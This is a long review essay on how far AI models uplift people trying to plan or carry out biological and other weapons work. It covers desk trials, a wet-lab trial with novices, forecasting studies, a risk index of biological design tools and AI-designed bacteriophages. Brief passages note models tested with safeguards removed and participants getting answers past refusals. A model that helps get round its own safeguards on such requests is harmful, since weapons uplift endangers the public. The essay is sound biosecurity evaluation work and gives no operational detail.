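Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scoring guide. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. From the unrounded scores, Anthropic calculated uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

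The gain with Opus 4 is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the ratio of the Opus 4 score to the control score is very imprecise. The system card gives each score a margin of 13 points either way, so at the extremes the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12). The card also mentions neither random assignment nor blind grading, so differences between the groups' members or a grader's expectations may have contributed to the gain.

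Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that the plans were 63% of the way to working. Anthropic had decided in advance that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. Because the control group scored 25%, even a perfect score with the model would have given an uplift of only 4 times, so the trial could not have reached the 5-times threshold. The measured uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic treated as close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

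Few developers were running such trials at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose trial of GPT-4 was by then more than a year old. A company that tests its own model and pays the graders has a conflict of interest, as Walsh warned. Outside testers avoid that conflict, but they usually can't get a version of the model without safeguards. RAND's teams had to argue with a chatbot to get answers, while Anthropic's participants used a model without those safeguards and could simply ask.

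The results for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, come from a different exercise, in virology. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests, average scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% with Mythos Preview used as an agent. The ratio is again about 2.5, but Mythos Preview may still help more than Opus 4 did, because the task and marking differ and a control score of 27% caps the ratio at 3.7. The count of critical failures is more informative. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, about a third fewer than the 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A typical plan still had several critical failures, any one of which might be enough to stop a real attempt, though these averages don't show how good the best plan was.

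### What a fourfold gain can hide

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The treatment group could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers, as a determined person presumably would. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question on four of the sets to 13 hours for the longest task.

The main result is the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% for unassisted novices and just over 17% for assisted ones, who still got most questions wrong.

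The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it is larger than the ratio of those two percentages, which is about 3.5. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%, close to the reported figure. The two kinds of ratio are similar when accuracy is low but differ more as accuracy rises. Going from 50% to 80%, for example, quadruples the odds but makes the person only 1.6 times as accurate.

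The low average conceals a lot of variation between task sets.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with LLMs | Experts, no LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | none |

Assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices were allowed 90 minutes or more, so some of the novices' lead may be due to the extra time.

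The long design task was the only task set on which the models gave no advantage. Everyone who took it received the key scientific paper at the start, and the researchers suspect that this meant participants had to read the information but not search for it. If they are right, LLMs help novices largely by finding and sorting relevant material. The evidence is thin, though, because only about 15 people did the task and its instructions accidentally omitted a required section.

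Small numbers are also a problem for the rest of the study. It had 57 participants, but ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, did all the work on six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without the models on a fixed schedule. This allows each person to be compared with themselves, but the results depend on how those ten people use chatbots.

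On most question sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who used models. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. That exception is weak evidence because the novices attempted only 18 of the questions and some participants had found questions from the set posted online.

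Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that adding a person made the answers worse because the other novices overruled good advice. If so, uplift could grow without new models as people learn when to trust existing ones. But a person who trusts a model completely will not catch its mistakes. Assisted novices who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. If a project needed five such answers, and the errors were independent, all five would be right about 2% of the time.

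The participants used models with their ordinary safeguards, and the study reports that 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. An AI system produced this figure by reading participants' written comments, so it includes anyone who simply didn't mention difficulty. The coding also looks noisy, since it recorded an "LLM refusal" at least once for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no LLM. Still, the gains in accuracy show that the safeguards did not prevent substantial help with these questions, many of which resemble ordinary laboratory problems.

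### Writing a plan and improving one

The largest of these trials is the July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. It had 527 participants, called red teams in the study, and 67 expert judges, and it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately. The participants had little training in the relevant science. Each received a scenario with a fixed attacker, target and budget, and planned the attack stage by stage. The nuclear scenario covered stealing and smuggling material, so it did not test help with designing a bomb.

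The researchers formed three groups in each of the four areas, with about 45 people in most of them. One group planned for a day with only the internet. A second planned for a day with the internet and an unreleased AI model. The third planned without the model on the first day, then revised the same plan with it on a second day. Comparing the plans from the first day shows how much the model helps someone start from nothing, which the study calls generative uplift. Comparing the third group's two versions shows how much the model helps someone who already has a plan, which the study calls revisionist uplift.

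Before the plans were scored, staff removed remarks that would have revealed the model. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime then scored each plan blind, and further judges joined when the four disagreed widely. The study counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure improved in both comparisons by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale.

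Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Gupta and colleagues describe them in their summary as slightly above it. For chemical weapons, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In at least one area, the model significantly improved one kind of planning and significantly worsened the other, which a trial measuring only one kind would have missed.

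The comparison for new plans is more trustworthy than the one for revised plans. The people who revised their plans had both the model and four more hours, and no group spent a second day revising without the model. Some of the apparent help with revision may therefore come from taking a second look. However, the strict definition of material uplift can understate a model's help. A model that greatly helped beginners write a first plan but did nothing for people who already had one would not meet the definition. A finding of "no material uplift" in biology therefore doesn't rule out some real help.

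The judges also rated how well the model taught. They considered its instruction expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. Good teaching in the chemical cases did not lead to scientifically better plans, which is a reason not to infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers.

All of these scores are opinions, and nobody can check them by trying the plans. Both kinds of judge estimated the chance that each complete plan would work. For the biological plans written or revised with the model, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while the terrorism and crime specialists put it at 19.6%. Comparisons between groups of participants are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because a judge who overestimates one group's chances will probably overestimate the others' too.

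The study also compared the plans' estimated chances of success with the record of past plots. Only 3 of 42 past radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, so the standard for radiological plans was 7%, compared with 55% for chemical plans. The radiological plans exceeded their standard with an estimated 23% and the chemical plans fell short of theirs with 11%, but much of that contrast comes from the difference between the standards. Amazon retrained the model and changed its filters before wider release, and Gupta and colleagues report that it then fell below all the thresholds.

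Nobody carries out the plans in these trials, and how much that matters depends on how much of weapon-making people can learn from text. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls written trials imperfect proxies, since a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people overstate the importance of practical skill. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and they think an LLM could put into words much of what such a project requires. One success in chemistry is limited evidence about biology, where the materials are alive and fail in less obvious ways, but it does show that a good written plan can sometimes greatly help a determined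 person.

### Why later trials tend to find more uplift

The trials differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain the trend.

| Trial | Model and safeguards | Task | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two models from summer 2023, safeguards on | Teams plan an attack | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale, not significant |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, refusals removed for biologists only | Individuals do five research tasks | 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 for students, out of 10, not significant after correction |
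| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | Participants draft an acquisition plan | 63% against 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several models from 2025, safeguards on | Novices do biology and coding tasks | About 17% against 5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unreleased model, before added safeguards | Novices write or revise an attack plan | Material uplift in one area of four |

Better models very likely explain part of the difference between Anthropic's results and RAND's. Anthropic gives this as the reason, and its own trials offer the clearest evidence. Under the same updated marking scheme, uplift was 1.53 times with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 with Opus 4. The groups were small, but the order is consistent with better models causing the gains.

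Removing refusals probably helped too, but it can't be the full explanation. The biologists in OpenAI's trial used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse their questions, and their scores rose by only about a tenth of the scale. Zhang and colleagues found large gains with the safeguards left on.

RAND's trial was small, but it could have detected an effect as large as the one Anthropic later measured with Opus 4. That gain was 38 points out of 100, or about three points on RAND's scale, and RAND could have detected a gain of one point. OpenAI's result for biologists would be about 0.8 points on the same scale, slightly too small for RAND to detect. The two early trials are therefore compatible with each other, but both are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as Anthropic's unless the models or the tasks had changed.

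The two studies set different tasks. RAND asked teams for a complete attack plan, in which the steps have to fit together and one bad step can ruin the whole. The teams usually included someone with a background in biology, which left less room for a model to help. Zhang and colleagues gave people with almost no background in biology separate questions, of a kind that models were already answering better than experts, so a novice could score higher by copying the model's answers.

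This may be why the biological result from Gupta and colleagues closely resembles RAND's, even though they used a newer model and a far larger sample. Their participants also had six hours for a first plan, while Anthropic's had up to two days. A real attacker could take months, and none of these trials measures how much a model would help over that long.

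## Controlled trials in a working laboratory

Experts can give a high mark to a plan that its author couldn't carry out. To see what a model adds to practical work, researchers have to put people in a wet lab, a laboratory for hands-on biology or chemistry, and check whether their experiments succeed. Few teams have done this, because it takes months and is expensive. The largest attempt by far is a trial that Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025.

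### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

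All participants could attempt five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, which together resemble the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself, and the researchers kept the tasks separate, so nobody took a project from start to finish.

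Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work alone. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work.

The outcome measures were more objective than those in the desk trials. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples, so that the assessors worked blind. A count of living cells also leaves less room for opinion than a score for a written plan. The researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial, but before they knew who had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry consortium, was among the funders and could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

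The main measure was whether a person succeeded at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Active Site also published the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
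| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

People with models did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the people who had them about 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

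Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells widened to 80% against 63%, enough to pass the 5% threshold for statistical significance. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because excluding people who dropped out undoes some of the balance that random assignment provides, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The models probably helped people grow cells, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

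### Why so few completions leave so much open

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and with numbers this small, luck can easily hide a real effect. If each person without a model had a 6.6% chance of completing them, a group of 76 would average five successes, but about 94% of such trials would produce anywhere from two to nine.

Suppose models truly doubled the chance of success, from 4% to 8%. We would then expect about three completions in the internet group and six in the model group. The trial found five and four, each only two away from the expected number. The result is therefore compatible with a true doubling, and also with a halving. The estimated ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate without one is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

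The comparison also depended on whether the same people happened to succeed at several tasks. About 14 people with models produced the virus, compared with 9 without, but only 4 of those 14 also completed the other core tasks, compared with 5 of the 9. If two more of the 14 had done so, 6 people with models would have completed all the core tasks, compared with 5 without.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish, and chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 19% would complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

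To get a more precise estimate, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that a person with access to the models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models may therefore have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success, but the analysis gives about an 86% probability that they helped. For all three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than a test planned from the start. It is still the best available estimate of how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory, and it makes a very large average effect unlikely.

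The models also seem to have helped people get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without. That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps. A separate analysis of how far each person got is more informative, and it gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped. People who get further in eight weeks might succeed more often if they had six months, but the trial ended too soon to tell.

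### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the people who had forecast it. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was for 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%.

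The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they did not expect the models to make much difference. Their second median was 1.3 times their first, a ratio close to the trial's pooled estimate. The ratio was 2.0 for the superforecasters and about 2.3 for the whole sample. With only 17 virologists, this could easily be luck, but it suggests that a forecaster can be wrong about how hard laboratory work is and still be roughly right about how much a model helps.

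After learning the result, the forecasters expected that 7% of people with access to models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These are small increases, considering how quickly models had improved on written biology tests.

### Smaller studies

Before Active Site's results came out, the best public evidence was the Los Alamos pilot. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five used only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Three people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without it.

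If the model made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot can't show what either group would have managed alone.

The observers' findings may be more useful than the scores. In preparatory sessions, participants tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to fix this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should focus on recording where people go wrong, because aptitude and motivation vary too much for a simple test of success or failure.

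They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can finish unaided. The drawback is that when nearly everyone fails, as in the Active Site trial, even 153 participants are too few to measure the effect on the final result. Both teams advise scoring the steps within a task separately, which partly solves this problem.

Anthropic ran an earlier pilot in 2024 with only eight participants and basic tasks. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested, though such a small trial with easy tasks is weak evidence.

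The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a more worrying conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an LLM, and that models were significantly more helpful for troubleshooting than experts with doctorates. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Active Site result, since some of Active Site's novices also succeeded with models. To measure the uplift, we would also need to know how many people would succeed at AISI's tasks without a model.

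OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio tested whether a model could improve a procedure that scientists already know how to perform (OpenAI, *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, 2025). GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine, harmless procedure for copying DNA, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of starting material.

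That figure is not comparable to the 1.4 from the Active Site trial, because it measures the yield of one procedure performed by experts, and no control group tried to improve the same procedure without the model. Most of the gain came from one simple change, which raised the yield 36-fold, while a more original one raised it 2.6-fold. Many other proposals looked good at first but had smaller effects when the scientists retested them. Even so, the project is good evidence that a model can contribute useful ideas when the people using it have the practical skills to test them.

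The project also tried replacing those practical skills with a robot. When the robot carried out an early version of the improved procedure, the yield rose 2.1-fold, close to the 2.4-fold improvement humans got. But the robot's absolute yields were about a tenth of the humans', so it was a poor replacement for a trained person.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some people read the Active Site result as confirmation that hands-on skill is what holds novices back. This fits the view of Romero-Severson and colleagues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. The participants' opinions offer some support for this reading. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants who had models also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the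 models were helping.

The differences between tasks are harder to explain if models did not help mainly because the work depends on practical skill. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the people without models managed it, and it was the task on which models helped most clearly. Models gave no measurable advantage in joining DNA, even though an important part of that task is done at a computer.

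Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. They questioned three models from 2024 about producing a virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. But nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory. The Active Site trial comes closer to testing their conclusion, and its result is evidence against the strongest version of that conclusion. Participants who had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned did not complete the core tasks more often than participants who had no model.

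A fair objection is that paid volunteers with eight weeks are a poor substitute for someone determined to cause harm, who might persist for a year. But the extra time would also help a person without a model, and we can't tell from the trial whether people with or without one would gain more from it.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make a more careful case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They point out that the term covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

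The trial supports much of the first part of this argument. Within weeks, 78% of people with no teacher and no model learned to measure liquids, and 55% learned to grow cells. Far fewer joined DNA or produced the virus, which fits the longer estimates for whole procedures. Jia and colleagues also point to the 7,500 students who enter a yearly biological engineering competition. This is weaker evidence because these students usually have teachers and working laboratories.

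The trial doesn't settle the main question, which is whether the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Active Site notes that its harmless virus is generally considered easier to make than influenza. The participants also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But five novices completed the core tasks in two months with only the internet to help them. That is somewhat worrying for anyone who counts on inexperience for protection, regardless of how much the models added.

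### Wrong advice from the models

Another explanation for the lack of uplift, from a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, is that the models often gave people bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting practical work.

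In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models appeared to have chosen correctly. Since only 12 finished the task, practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But that analysis counted a choice as correct if the right pieces were among those a person requested. Many people had requested several extra pieces, and the notebooks showed that many of them then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt and found that only 29 had an approach that could have worked.

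| What happened to the 77 people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested any materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
| Had a workable approach but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who had a workable approach, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 12 of 56 (21%) in the original analysis. More people failed because they chose a bad approach than because they made a mistake at the bench, so the trial is weaker evidence for a skill barrier than it first seemed. Practical work was still a serious obstacle, since more than half of the people who chose a workable approach failed.

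Rodriguez and colleagues sensibly say only that success at the practical stage "could be as high as 41%". The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case better advice would help the others less. If we optimistically assume that all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and that 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the DNA task. That would be 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the people without models, a ratio of about 1.75. The effect would be substantially larger than the trial found, but not enormous.

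Perfect advice on the DNA task alone could have raised the number of people with models who completed all the core tasks from 4 to at most 14, because only about 14 of them produced the virus. That would be 18% of the group, nearly three times the rate among people without models. In practice the number would probably have been lower, although people who spent less time on the DNA task would have had more time for the others.

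The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice, which explains why they did not help much. But the breakdown covers only the people with models, so it can't show that they would have chosen better without them. More than 80% of the people without models also failed the DNA task, so choosing the right pieces was evidently hard for everyone.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Both improvements should help novices, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. The forecasters' prediction of 7% for 2026 now looks too low.

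The reanalysis gives good reason to think the 2025 result is out of date, but only another trial can show by how much. When researchers select cases where older models made mistakes, newer models are likely to look better partly because of that selection. A newer model might also make different mistakes later in the work, at stages that people following the 2025 advice never reached. And the participants had to understand the advice, trust it and carry it out.

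### The missing trials

Such a trial would be slow by AI companies' standards. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site study, wrote in a post for the testing organisation METR that the study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the study. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used at each release can be trusted. This approach works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which rules out open-weight models.

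Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developer is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models, but it gives no results.

The larger gap is that, as of December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared trained specialists' laboratory work with and without a model. The OpenAI project came closest, but it had no comparison group.

AI probably helps specialists differently from novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Someone who could spot wrong advice about the DNA task would have avoided the mistake that stopped so many of Active Site's participants. But a specialist might have known what to do without AI. Zhang and colleagues found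 a fourfold gain for novices working at a computer, but we can't tell from that result or the Active Site trial which effect is larger for specialists.

The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that specialists are the group to worry about and that novices are the wrong people to test. That goes too far if the fear is that many more people will become capable of an attack. The argument is more persuasive if the fear is that an already capable group will do something worse, because a trial with novices provides very little evidence about that risk.

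Righetti agrees that trials of experts are needed but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. The trials would also need closer oversight, since skilled people doing original dual-use research could produce something dangerous. A reader of the essay suggested that about 100 experts would be enough, but a trial of that size would reliably detect only a large effect. If half the experts succeeded without a model, 50 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 25 percentage points, and the trial would probably miss a gain of 10.

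## Tests of specialised biology and chemistry design tools

AI's added help to specialists matters most with biological design tools, because few other people can use them. A novice can ask a chat model what to do next and get an answer in words, whereas a design tool produces biological data, such as the likely shape of a protein, the predicted effect of a mutation, or a new sequence. Drug and vaccine researchers use these tools to propose molecules that should bind to a chosen target. Chemists have similar tools for small molecules.

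The user of a design tool has to know what to ask for and judge which of its many suggestions are worth testing in the laboratory. In the Active Site trial, only about one novice in six joined pieces of DNA successfully, so even an excellent design would have been useless to most of the others. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some of these tools could advance the scientific frontier rather than lower skill barriers. The likely misuser is therefore a trained specialist, or a state that employs many of them, who might use the tool to do something they could not do before.

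General AI agents may allow more people to use biology and chemistry design tools. Developers are adding chat interfaces to the tools, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little research on how much more accessible this makes them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents and design tools together may have abilities that testers would miss if they examined each alone. A better interface can't do the laboratory work, so it would probably help a biologist who is bad with software more than it would help a complete beginner.

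An early warning came from chemistry in 2022, when researchers showed that a drug-discovery tool meant to make molecules less toxic could be used to make them more toxic. The *International AI Safety Report* still cites this result. Most published work since then has concerned biology.

### How many tools are worrying

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse. The figure comes from the Global Risk Index, which RAND's European branch produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The raters defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and searched for published examples. They found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries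 and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. They rated each tool on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into a single score with three levels.

| Level | Tools | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern, action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Lowest | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

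The 23% is 13 of the 57 tools scored. The raters chose those 57 for being advanced and did not score the other thousand or so, which means the percentage doesn't show how common dangerous tools are among all biological tools.

Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools deserve deeper assessment, including hands-on testing, so a Red rating is also not a finding that the tool would help someone do harm. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that several of the Red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. How well a tool does this matters a great deal, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes one model that had only modest success at identifying immune-evading variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Vaccine designers want the same predictions, so the function alone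 is weak evidence of who benefits.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders can't check the ratings, because the index doesn't name the tools. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 13 is too many or too few. Withholding the names is probably sensible, though, since a public list of the most worrying tools would help people who want to misuse them.

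Of the 13 Red tools, eight (61.5%) were fully open source. Availability counts towards the rating, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red. Of the 57 tools, 47 had at least one open-source component.

Many of these tools also need only modest computing power, as Zakaria notes, so limits on the sale of advanced chips may not affect them. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The refusals that developers train into chatbots are hard to apply to these tools, because a conversation often reveals what the user wants, while a request to make a protein more stable looks the same whether the protein is for a medicine or a weapon. Developers can instead leave data on dangerous pathogens out of the training, or restrict who can use the tool, as Google DeepMind does with its protein designer AlphaProteo.

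Any one-off rating will soon be out of date. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the raters assessed them. RAND is now building a continuously updated version, and will publish summaries but share the details only with trusted governments.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

The best-known laboratory test of a design tool involved bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, to write complete phage genomes. They posted their results in September 2025, and *Science* published them in August 2026.

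Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that AI models generated thousands of candidate genomes, from which researchers selected nearly 300. They managed to build 285, and 16 of those (5.6%) produced phages that reproduced and killed *E. coli*. Some of the 16 beat phiX174, a well-studied natural phage, in direct competition. A mixture of them also worked against bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174. This is promising for medicine because doctors want to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

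These phages are no danger to people. They didn't grow even in a second laboratory strain of *E. coli*, according to Plenty of Room's *Is the age of generative biology here?*, and Evo's training data left out viruses that infect plants or animals. Some biosecurity experts are alarmed that a model wrote a whole working viral genome, apparently for the first time. In *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Pappas reports that the precautions were largely voluntary, that the model is open source, and that others have already adapted it for new tasks. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told her that researchers should not extend the work to viruses that infect more complex organisms without safeguards.

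Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data may not stop a model from designing them. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that nobody knows whether a model must be trained on a particular kind of virus to reproduce it, or whether a more general collection of genomes would be enough. She said it is also unknown how long it would take to get from the first signs of this ability to a full ability to design viruses.

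People disagree about how novel Evo's designs were. All of them were more than 90% similar to known phages, and in *guess i was wrong about aixbio risks* a forum writer withdrew an earlier alarm after noticing that figure. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a December essay by a blogger with some academic background in phages, gives the fullest criticism. It compares the project to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem and then giving it the opening line. A slightly garbled version of the poem would show that the model had learned it, but would be far from showing that the model could write poetry.

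A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, made the related criticism that the study did not compare Evo with simpler ways of varying a known genome. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Evo's success rate, 16 working phages in about 300 attempts, is any better than a simpler method's.

The poem comparison probably understates slightly what the model did. PhiX174 has a genome of about 5,400 letters, so a design that matched it at 95% of positions would still differ at about 270. That many random changes would almost always stop a virus from working, so Evo had learned something about the changes a phage can survive. The researchers' abstract, which PREreview reproduces, also mentions a working phage with a component from an evolutionarily distant relative. Plenty of Room notes that many of the designs would count as highly novel genomes, and some as new species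 by some standards.

Designs closer to phiX174 were more likely to work, which may be the more important result for security. If the model becomes less reliable as its designs differ more from its training data, the study is weak evidence for the most frightening possibility, that a model could design a virus unlike any that exists. It is better evidence that models can produce working variations on a virus that scientists know well.

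The same essay by eukaryote that disputes the novelty claim also calls for the research to stop "while we're ahead". BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses* argues instead that such research must happen in the open, though it too accepts that the biosecurity concerns are serious.

### Whether DNA screening catches redesigned proteins

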